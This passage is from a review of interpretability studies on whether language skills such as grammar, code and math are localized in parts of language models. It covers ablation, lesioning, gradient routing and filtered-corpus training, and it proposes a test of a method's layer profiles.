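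Cross-task performance gives some support to a division. Circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, and when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. Both measures could be right, because overlap counts every shared connection equally, while cross-task performance depends on whether two circuits share the important ones. Still, a median of 0.11 means a circuit for one formal task is usually very bad at another.

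The circuits also had a common core. All of them included every feed-forward block, and most of the connections they all shared ran between these blocks, at every depth. Excluding this core from the comparison at least halved the circuits, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The tasks evidently share some general processing, while the rest of each circuit is mostly specific to its task. This is evidence against a single language module, but it is compatible with many small, partly separate mechanisms.

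In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged models and then looked at which language symptoms appeared, rather than starting from a particular task. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and different patients lose different abilities. The researchers zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, in five models with about a billion parameters each, and had the damaged models answer 20 prompts from a text-based aphasia test. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers for symptoms such as unclear meaning or getting stuck on a phrase.

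Damage to feed-forward matrices produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, compared with 56.8% for attention matrices. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, off-topic or formulaic answers, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. These differences were consistent across model families but small. After feed-forward damage, no symptom's rate was more than about 2 points above its average for all damage. The result changed little when the researchers replaced weights with their averages instead of zero.

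The symptom profiles didn't closely match those in 6,000 samples of human speech, most from people with aphasia. Some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, but the mixtures of symptoms and their overall frequency were very different. Damage to early layers caused disproportionately many problems with both syntax and meaning, which is hard to reconcile with a simple progression from one to the other through the layers.

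In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several at once. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Removing the same percentage of selected neurons did more harm in larger models. These results are compatible, because a larger model may be able to do without any one layer but still need a set of neurons spread over many layers. Damaging one layer at a time would then fail to reveal those neurons.

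### Tasks that depend on a few parts

Some models lose skills much narrower than language in general, such as math, programming and rhyming, when researchers switch off only a few attention heads. To find these heads without testing each one, Bair and colleagues switched off random groups of heads and measured the model's score on a task each time. They then fitted an equation that predicts the score by adding up a separate effect for each head. A penalty on the size of the effects set most of them to zero, leaving a few heads that accounted for the drops in score. This usually took around 100 to 200 tests, compared with over 1,000 for testing every head in Llama-3.1-8B.

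They then zeroed the five most important heads for each task. These are the drops in percentage points, with the range across six models:

| Target | Drop on the target | Drop on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Writing code | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Producing swear words | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

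Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on math word problems by 6.0 points on average and other scores by less than 3. The chosen heads clearly matter, but the general benchmarks are all multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to abilities the model needs only when it writes a long answer. The results for swearing are also uncertain, because they come from 12 prompts and varied widely between runs. A model may also stop listing swear words while still knowing them.

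These figures also leave out some heads that were among the most important for several tasks. Bair and colleagues call these heads universal and excluded them before measuring how selective the damage was. Removing one universal head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered math scores by 81 points, code by 63 and the general benchmarks by 38. Math therefore depends on a few heads that other tasks hardly use and on others that many tasks share. When the researchers kept the heads specific to a task and removed most others, the model did badly, so the specific heads were necessary but far from sufficient.

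Two of the five math heads accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier study found that one of the two tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. These heads seem to retrieve the numbers, so the task can look highly localized even if other parts of the model do much of the calculation.

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, removed single weights instead of heads. They ranked each weight by its estimated effect on the model's loss on code and removed those that ranked highly for code but not for Wikipedia text. Their control is one of the best in this group of studies. It removes the same number of weights from each matrix, with a similar distribution of sizes. These are the results for removing up to 0.5% of the weights:

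| Model and condition | Programming (%) | Math (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 8.29 |
| Code weights removed | 0.0 | 18.0 | 15.25 |
| Matched weights removed | 59.8 | 74.5 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B: original | 38.4 | 54.0 | 6.26 |
| Code weights removed | 0.0 | 32.0 | 7.84 |
| Matched weights removed | 32.3 | 39.0 | 6.57 |

The code weights mattered far more for programming than the matched weights did, but math performance also fell sharply in Llama when they were ablated. Kum and colleagues therefore call them "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". They also write that the model keeps working as a language model, but that description is too favorable because its perplexity almost doubled.

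A score of zero can also make the loss look more complete than it is, because a program usually fails if any important part is wrong. If a program has 60 tokens and the damage gives each a 5% chance of a fatal error, only about 5% of programs (0.95⁶⁰) will work, even though 95% of the tokens are still right. A multiple-choice test of general ability is much less sensitive to such errors, so the same damage can look like total loss on the programming test and a mild decline on the multiple-choice test.

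The study mainly tested whether the same weights still mattered after changes that developers often make before releasing a model, such as storing the weights less precisely, deleting some of them, or training with low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning. In all 21 cases, removing the original code weights from the changed model still reduced programming performance to zero or close to it. But rerunning the selection on the changed model picked out a median of only about 60% of the original weights, and as few as 22% in one case. Rerunning it on an unchanged model with different text samples picked out over 92%.

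Removing the weights that both selections picked did more damage than removing either group picked by only one in 20 of the 21 cases, but it eliminated programming completely in only four. Intervening on a set of weights can therefore be effective even when a new search would select a rather different set.

### One grammatical contrast at a time

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect grammatical errors. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of six models into simpler features. For each of 13 phenomena in BLiMP, they chose the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on their grammatical counterparts. Removing a true error detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

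The first part happened for most phenomena, but grammatical sentences usually changed too. The table shows some results for GPT-2, where the researchers removed 15 features at a time. The numbers are changes in the log-probability of the whole sentence, in nats, and the last column is the first change minus the second:

| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences | Reduction in the preference for grammatical sentences |
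|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb ("keys are") | +0.26 | +0.23 | 0.03 |
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Reflexive pronoun and its noun ("Mary … herself") | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Questions with "what" and "who" | +0.59 | +0.20 | 0.39 |

Removing random features changed these sentences by less than 0.05. Removing the features chosen for subject-verb agreement had a larger effect, but it was barely specific to agreement, since ungrammatical sentences became about 30% more probable and grammatical ones about 26% more probable. Removing the features chosen for questions was more selective and affected ungrammatical sentences three times as much as grammatical ones.

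Hardy and Padó required a detector to pass three tests: it had to affect ungrammatical sentences, leave grammatical ones stable and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Only one phenomenon passed all three with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2. This negative result is partly due to their formula for the third test, which checks whether the damaged model gives ungrammatical sentences a higher probability on average than grammatical ones, rather than comparing how much each changed. Subject-verb agreement failed because the model still gave the correct sentences a higher probability, although the ungrammatical ones had changed slightly more. The licensing of words like "ever" passed, but the model favored the wrong sentences by 3.8 nats even when random features were removed.

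The GPT-2 results are also inconsistent. The overview lists one phenomenon as passing all three tests in some layer, but the detailed results, which use the layer where each phenomenon passed the most tests, show none passing all three. The finding that ablation also affects grammatical sentences is more secure, since it recurs in most models and persisted when the researchers removed only the strongest feature.

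Even a perfect version of this experiment would not settle whether agreement is modular, because a model can get agreement right without an error detector. It can make "are" more probable after a plural subject, using features that are also active in correct sentences. Hardy and Padó also acknowledge that their score may have missed the relevant features, or that these features may be merged with others by the autoencoders or spread over several layers.

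There is little evidence on whether different kinds of agreement share the same units. Hardy and Padó found no feature common to all 13 phenomena, but that doesn't rule out features common to the three kinds of agreement. There is a hint of sharing in the circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from whole components. The circuit for subject-verb agreement also did relatively well at forming plurals and at matching "he" or "she" to a noun. But so did the circuit for words like "ever", which involves neither number nor gender, so whatever the tasks share may be unrelated to agreement. A direct test would remove the units chosen for one kind of agreement and measure the damage to the others.

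### Skill, unit and control

Broad skills look more modular than narrow ones partly because of how researchers count damage. Suppose an ablation destroys 20 separate abilities that a model needs only for Chinese, and damages nothing else. The ablation is perfectly selective if the target is Chinese, but if the target is one Chinese construction, it also destroys 19 other abilities. In studies of whole languages, all harm to grammar, vocabulary and spelling counts as success, while in studies of agreement, most of it counts as a side effect.

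The skills themselves also differ. Armstrong and colleagues used the same models and the same measure of preference for languages and school subjects, and found strongly selective neurons only for languages. If their explanation is right, selectivity depends on how distinctive a skill's tokens are, and size matters only because large categories such as Chinese tend to have their own tokens. Most grammatical contrasts have no tokens of their own. Agreement, for example, affects common verbs throughout English text, so we shouldn't expect it to have many neurons of its own. An unusual construction with its own vocabulary might be more separate than agreement, despite being a smaller skill.

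Hanna and colleagues compared connections, whole components and neurons on the same tasks, and found no single region for formal language with any of them. The choice of unit affected the results less than changing the measure from overlap to cross-task performance. The unit matters more when a skill is spread over many layers, as in the 7-billion-parameter model that showed no symptoms after damage to one layer.

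Controls can change the conclusion even for the same skill and the same unit. In Mistral, removing the code weights lowered the math score by 22 points, but removing the matched control weights lowered it by 15, so most of the loss may have had nothing to do with code. In Llama-3.1-8B, the losses were 63.5 and 7 points, which is strong evidence that math and code share weights. Without the matched control, both models would have seemed to show this sharing.

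No study in this group used a control found by an equally thorough search. Bair and colleagues chose their heads because removing them harmed the task, then compared them with heads chosen at random. Wang and Veitch's trained edits worked at heads that had looked useless under a weaker test, so comparing selected heads with random ones can exaggerate a location's importance. The problem is less serious for zeroing than for trained edits, because zeroing can't add anything new to a head. But a fair control would still apply the same search to other tasks and measure how often it finds heads that look equally selective.

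These methods also can't settle Fu and colleagues' claim that a skill occupies a few directions across many layers. A direction can combine small contributions from thousands of neurons, so agreement could have its own directions while sharing every neuron with other skills. Removing neurons would then make agreement look distributed even if it occupied only a few directions.

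## Could the method be checked on a model in which the location is known?

Fu and colleagues ran SCALPEL only on finished models such as Llama-3.2-1B. Nobody knows which parts of these models handle subject-verb agreement, so nobody can say whether an adapter's layer profile for agreement is right. Fu and colleagues point out that their profiles fit theories of language processing, but a faulty method could also produce plausible profiles. If a profile were surprising, we couldn't tell whether it was a discovery or an error.

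Researchers can build a model in which the location is known by writing information into chosen weights, controlling which weights learn a skill during training, or designing the model around a computation they already understand. They can also leave a construction out of the training text, which gives a known answer for testing removal but not location.

### Information written into chosen weights

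In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) inserted whole sentences into models at known locations. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's feed-forward neurons and trained only the weights that carry those neurons' outputs into the residual stream, until the model had memorized the sentence. A good localization method should identify those neurons.

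GPT-2 XL has 307,200 such neurons, so 0.1% is about 307. The table shows the percentage of the planted neurons that each method found when it could name only as many as Chang and colleagues had planted:

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Switching off one neuron at a time | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not tested |
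| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Size of activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming both learn a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence. These two methods did best, and Chang and colleagues think this is because they evaluate many neurons together. Every method did far better than chance, but even the best ones selected the wrong neurons about half the time. When Hard Concrete was allowed to select five times as many neurons, it found 68% to 94% of the planted ones.

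Some of the misses may be due to the benchmark rather than the methods. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, training can change a neuron's weights without making recall of the sentence depend on that neuron. This is more likely when more neurons are trained than the sentence needs. When the sentence was planted in 1% of the neurons, the two mask methods found only 19% to 50% of them.

A second benchmark used text that the models had memorized in their original training. Nobody knew which neurons stored this text, so Chang and colleagues switched off the ones each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could no longer reproduce. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the target text by 57.7 points and on other memorized texts by 14.7. With integrated gradients, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points. The two benchmarks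 ranked the methods in the same order.

Chang and colleagues allowed only switching off parts of the model in this test, because an edit trained with gradients could succeed "even without good localization". SCALPEL's adapter is trained this way, so researchers testing it on a planted sentence would have to score its location separately from whether it removes the sentence.

The benchmark would need two changes before it could test a layer profile. First, Chang and colleagues scattered the planted neurons at random over all layers, so a correct profile would be flat. If each sentence were planted in only one or two layers, a correct profile would peak there. Second, the benchmark would need to plant a grammatical skill instead of a memorized sentence. A skill is much more complex because it has to work on sentences the model has never seen, and planting one requires control over what the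 model learns from a large amount of text.

### Skills trained into reserved parameters

Gradient routing provides this kind of control. In ordinary training, the model computes a gradient for each training example, which indicates how to change every weight to lower the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied the signal passing back through selected components by a mask that depends on the example:

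routed signal = m × ordinary signal

Setting m = 1 lets the training signal pass as usual, and setting m = 0 blocks it at that point. Each kind of example can have its own mask, so the researchers can choose which parts of the network learn from it. The masks don't change how the network computes its output.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that kept the code small. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by itself, since a code that an ordinary network learned from only one group of digits also worked well for the other.

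Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in 13 of the 20 layers for every dimension of the residual stream except one. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "California", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. They call this absorption. It helps researchers remove a subject when they can't label every relevant text, but it also means that a reserved part of the model can contain more than they deliberately put there.

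Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the feed-forward neurons in every layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove. Their training treated three kinds of text differently:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Only the reserved parameters change |
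| Labelled as something else | The reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| Unlabelled | All parameters take part and can change |

After training, setting the reserved parameters to zero removes the target knowledge. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the target. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, 0.7% of the information in the unlabelled Spanish text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest in this comparison was tiny by current standards.

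In this experiment, the researchers let text in both languages update the token embeddings, so the vectors for Spanish words lay outside the reserved part. The separation therefore applied to how the layers processed Spanish, but some knowledge of Spanish words could remain in the embeddings.

Their larger experiment used 254 million parameters and English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They expressed the model's loss as the share of the original training compute that an ordinary model would need to predict biology articles equally well:

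| Version | With the reserved part | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | 15% | 1% |
| Relaxed separation | 70% | 12% |

The strict version removed biology slightly more completely than leaving the biology articles out of training, which gave about 5%. But it had never learned biology well, so it would be a poor test for a method meant to find an existing skill. The relaxed version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also train the embeddings and the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks. It learned far more biology, and more of it remained after removal.

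Removing biology also harmed neighbouring subjects. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the strict version did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute. Leaving the biology articles out of training was equivalent to a reduction of only 7%. Some knowledge of these subjects had probably moved into the reserved part by absorption, as "Oregon" did. Similarly, a part reserved for subject-verb agreement might also learn to match "these" with "keys".

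Shilov and colleagues also compared the sizes of the gradients that English and Spanish texts produced in the bilingual model, relative to the size of the parameters. In the reserved part, Spanish produced much larger gradients than English. In the rest of the model, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, although very little Spanish had leaked there in the other experiments. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. SCALPEL's layer profile uses only the size of an adapter's update, so it might assign Spanish to layers that hold almost none of it.

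### Models with a known computation

Researchers can also compile a short program into a transformer by calculating the weights instead of training them. A program for subject-verb agreement might identify the subject in layer 1, copy its grammatical number to the verb's position in layer 2, and raise the score of the matching verb form in layer 3. An adapter could remove the skill by disrupting any of these steps. If its largest update were always in layer 3, even when researchers rewrote the program to do most of its computation in layer 1, the layer profile would be showing the location of the last step before the answer.

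Compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights can be zero, and they need only one copy of each piece of information. A model that only handles agreement also has no other skills for an adapter to damage, so selective removal would be too easy.

InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that are more like ordinary models, because researchers trained them to follow known circuits. Mueller and colleagues include it in their MIB benchmark and score each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. Suppose a model has five connections and the two true ones rank first and third. Five of the six pairs of a true and a false connection are in the right order, so the score is 0.83. Random rankings score 0.5 on average. The same measure would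 suit SCALPEL, with weight matrices ranked by the size of their updates.

Parameter decomposition works on a model that already exists. It splits each weight matrix into simple parts that add up to the original:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

The sum has the same form as in singular value decomposition, but parameter decomposition trains the parts so that, on any given text, switching off all but a few of them hardly changes the model's output. Its developers have tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

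The parts come from the model's own weights, whereas an adapter can add directions the model never used. Researchers could therefore find the parts a small model needs for agreement and check whether an adapter's update lies along the same directions. This comparison would test both methods if the model were a toy network with known mechanisms. In an ordinary model, the parts could be wrong or poorly labelled, so a match would show only that the two methods agree.

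### Models that never saw the construction

Researchers can also test whether an adapter's effect resembles real ignorance of a construction. Suppose they train a model on text from which they have deleted every sentence with a noun between the subject and its verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The model has no direct evidence of how agreement works across an intervening noun. It still has indirect evidence, which *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) defines as information from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical. Here, the remaining text includes "The keys are on the table" and phrases like "the keys to the cabinet" in other positions.

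This approach is called filtered-corpus training, and Patil, Jumelet and colleagues published it in 2024. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) includes a chapter on the method and reports results for a wide range of BLiMP contrasts. Filtering lowered accuracy relatively little, even in fairly small models with limited training data, so the models had evidently learned much of the grammar from other sentences.

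*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also found no consistent effect of removing direct evidence, in transformers or in LSTMs, an older kind of language model. One of its test cases was the contraction "wanna", which most speakers accept in "Who do you wanna invite?" but not in "Who do you wanna come?". Filtering made LSTMs worse on this contrast, but some other results improved. The paper suggests that filtering out complex sentences may make the remaining text easier to learn from.

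These results make it less clear what removing a grammatical skill means. If a model that never saw a construction still passes 85% of the minimal pairs that test it, an adapter that lowers accuracy to 50% has done more than undo what the model learned from examples of that construction. It may have damaged more general knowledge, or changed only how the model handles the test sentences. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the aim is to remove what the model learned from those examples or the whole skill.

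A filtered model would therefore be a useful comparison for SCALPEL. Researchers could train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, use SCALPEL to ablate the construction in the first, and compare the two on all 67 BLiMP sets. The models would match well if they had the same log-probability gaps on individual pairs, including pairs that test neighbouring skills. For agreement as a whole, filtering would remove most English sentences, so it would be more practical to train the second model on the text with randomly chosen verb forms, proposed earlier as a relearning control. Neither comparison would test a layer profile, because neither specifies where the skill is located.

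### A test with reserved layers

A direct test of the layer profile would combine gradient routing with SCALPEL. Researchers could train a 12-layer model on ordinary English, with about 64 million parameters, the size of Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model. They would reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in two layers for the target skill, subject-verb agreement.

Routing the entire loss at every verb would not work well, because the reserved part would also learn when to expect a verb and which verb is likely. The loss for a correct "are" can instead be split in two:

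−log P(are) = −log [P(are) + P(is)] − log [P(are) / (P(are) + P(is))]

The first term on the right trains the model to predict that one of the two forms comes next, and the second trains it to choose the correct one. If "are" has a probability of 0.60 and "is" has 0.10, the two terms are 0.36 and 0.15, which add up to the full loss of 0.51. Only the second term would train the reserved part, and that term would train nothing else. On some of the text, the researchers would switch the reserved part off and leave out the second term, so that the rest of the model learned to work without that part.

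The rest of the model would still learn which nouns are plural, because choosing between "this" and "these" depends on it. So the location would be known only for the step that uses the subject's number to choose a verb form.

Before training any adapters, the researchers would have to check that the skill sits where they planted it. The complete model should handle agreement about as well as an ordinary model of the same size, though it may not, judging by the strict version of the biology model. Setting the reserved part to zero should lower accuracy on agreement to about 50%, both on BLiMP and on ordinary sentences, and leave accuracy on other grammar sets nearly unchanged. If the model can still handle agreement, the rest of it has learned the skill too, and the location is no longer known.

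The researchers would then build four models. Three would have the reserved part in layers 3 and 4, layers 6 and 7, and layers 9 and 10 respectively, and the fourth would have it spread evenly over all 12 layers. Moving the reserved part controls for some layers being easy to edit regardless of the skill. For each model, the researchers would train at least five removal adapters from different random starts. They would choose the training settings only by how well the adapters removed agreement and preserved everything else, without looking at the profiles.

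In the first three models, the two layers with the largest updates should be the two reserved ones. A random ranking would put both reserved layers in the top two once in 66 tries, and would do so in all three models about once in 290,000. Different adapters for the same model don't count as independent successes, since they could all be biased toward the same layers. Comparing them shows how much the profile depends on the random start.

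A finer score could measure where the update falls within each layer. In the first matrix of a feed-forward block, each row of the update BA corresponds to one neuron. If the researchers reserve 64 of 2,048 neurons for the skill, an evenly spread update has about 3% of its squared norm in those rows, and a well-placed one should have much more. The block's output matrix is less suitable because A determines how the update weights the neurons there, and A may stay close to its random initial values.

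| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The peak follows the reserved layers, and the profile of the fourth model is nearly flat | Supports reading the profile as a map |
| The peak stays in the same layers in all four models | The profile shows which layers are easiest to edit |
| The peak comes a few layers after the reserved part | The profile shows where an adapter can cancel the result |
| The peak changes with the random start | A single profile is unreliable |
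| The fourth model has a sharp, repeatable peak | The method can make a distributed skill look localized |

Only the first result would support Fu and colleagues' interpretation. The others would count against it, even if every adapter removed agreement cleanly. If the adapters failed to remove agreement at all, we would learn little about layer profiles, but we would know that the removal method doesn't work well even on a skill with a compact location.

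Researchers could also use the same models to measure how often an adapter removes agreement when it is trained in the wrong place. They would train adapters only in layers without reserved parameters, as in a random-location control, and count how many remove agreement as effectively as adapters in the reserved layers. Researchers can only guess this rate on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which places are wrong.

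A failure in this test would be more informative than a success. The routing makes agreement more compact than it is likely to be in Llama, so a method that can't find the reserved layers has little chance of mapping a naturally trained skill. A method that finds them might still fail when the skill is less concentrated. Researchers could test this by relaxing the separation in steps, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology, and recording how much of the skill lies outside the reserved layers when those layers can no longer be identified from the profile.
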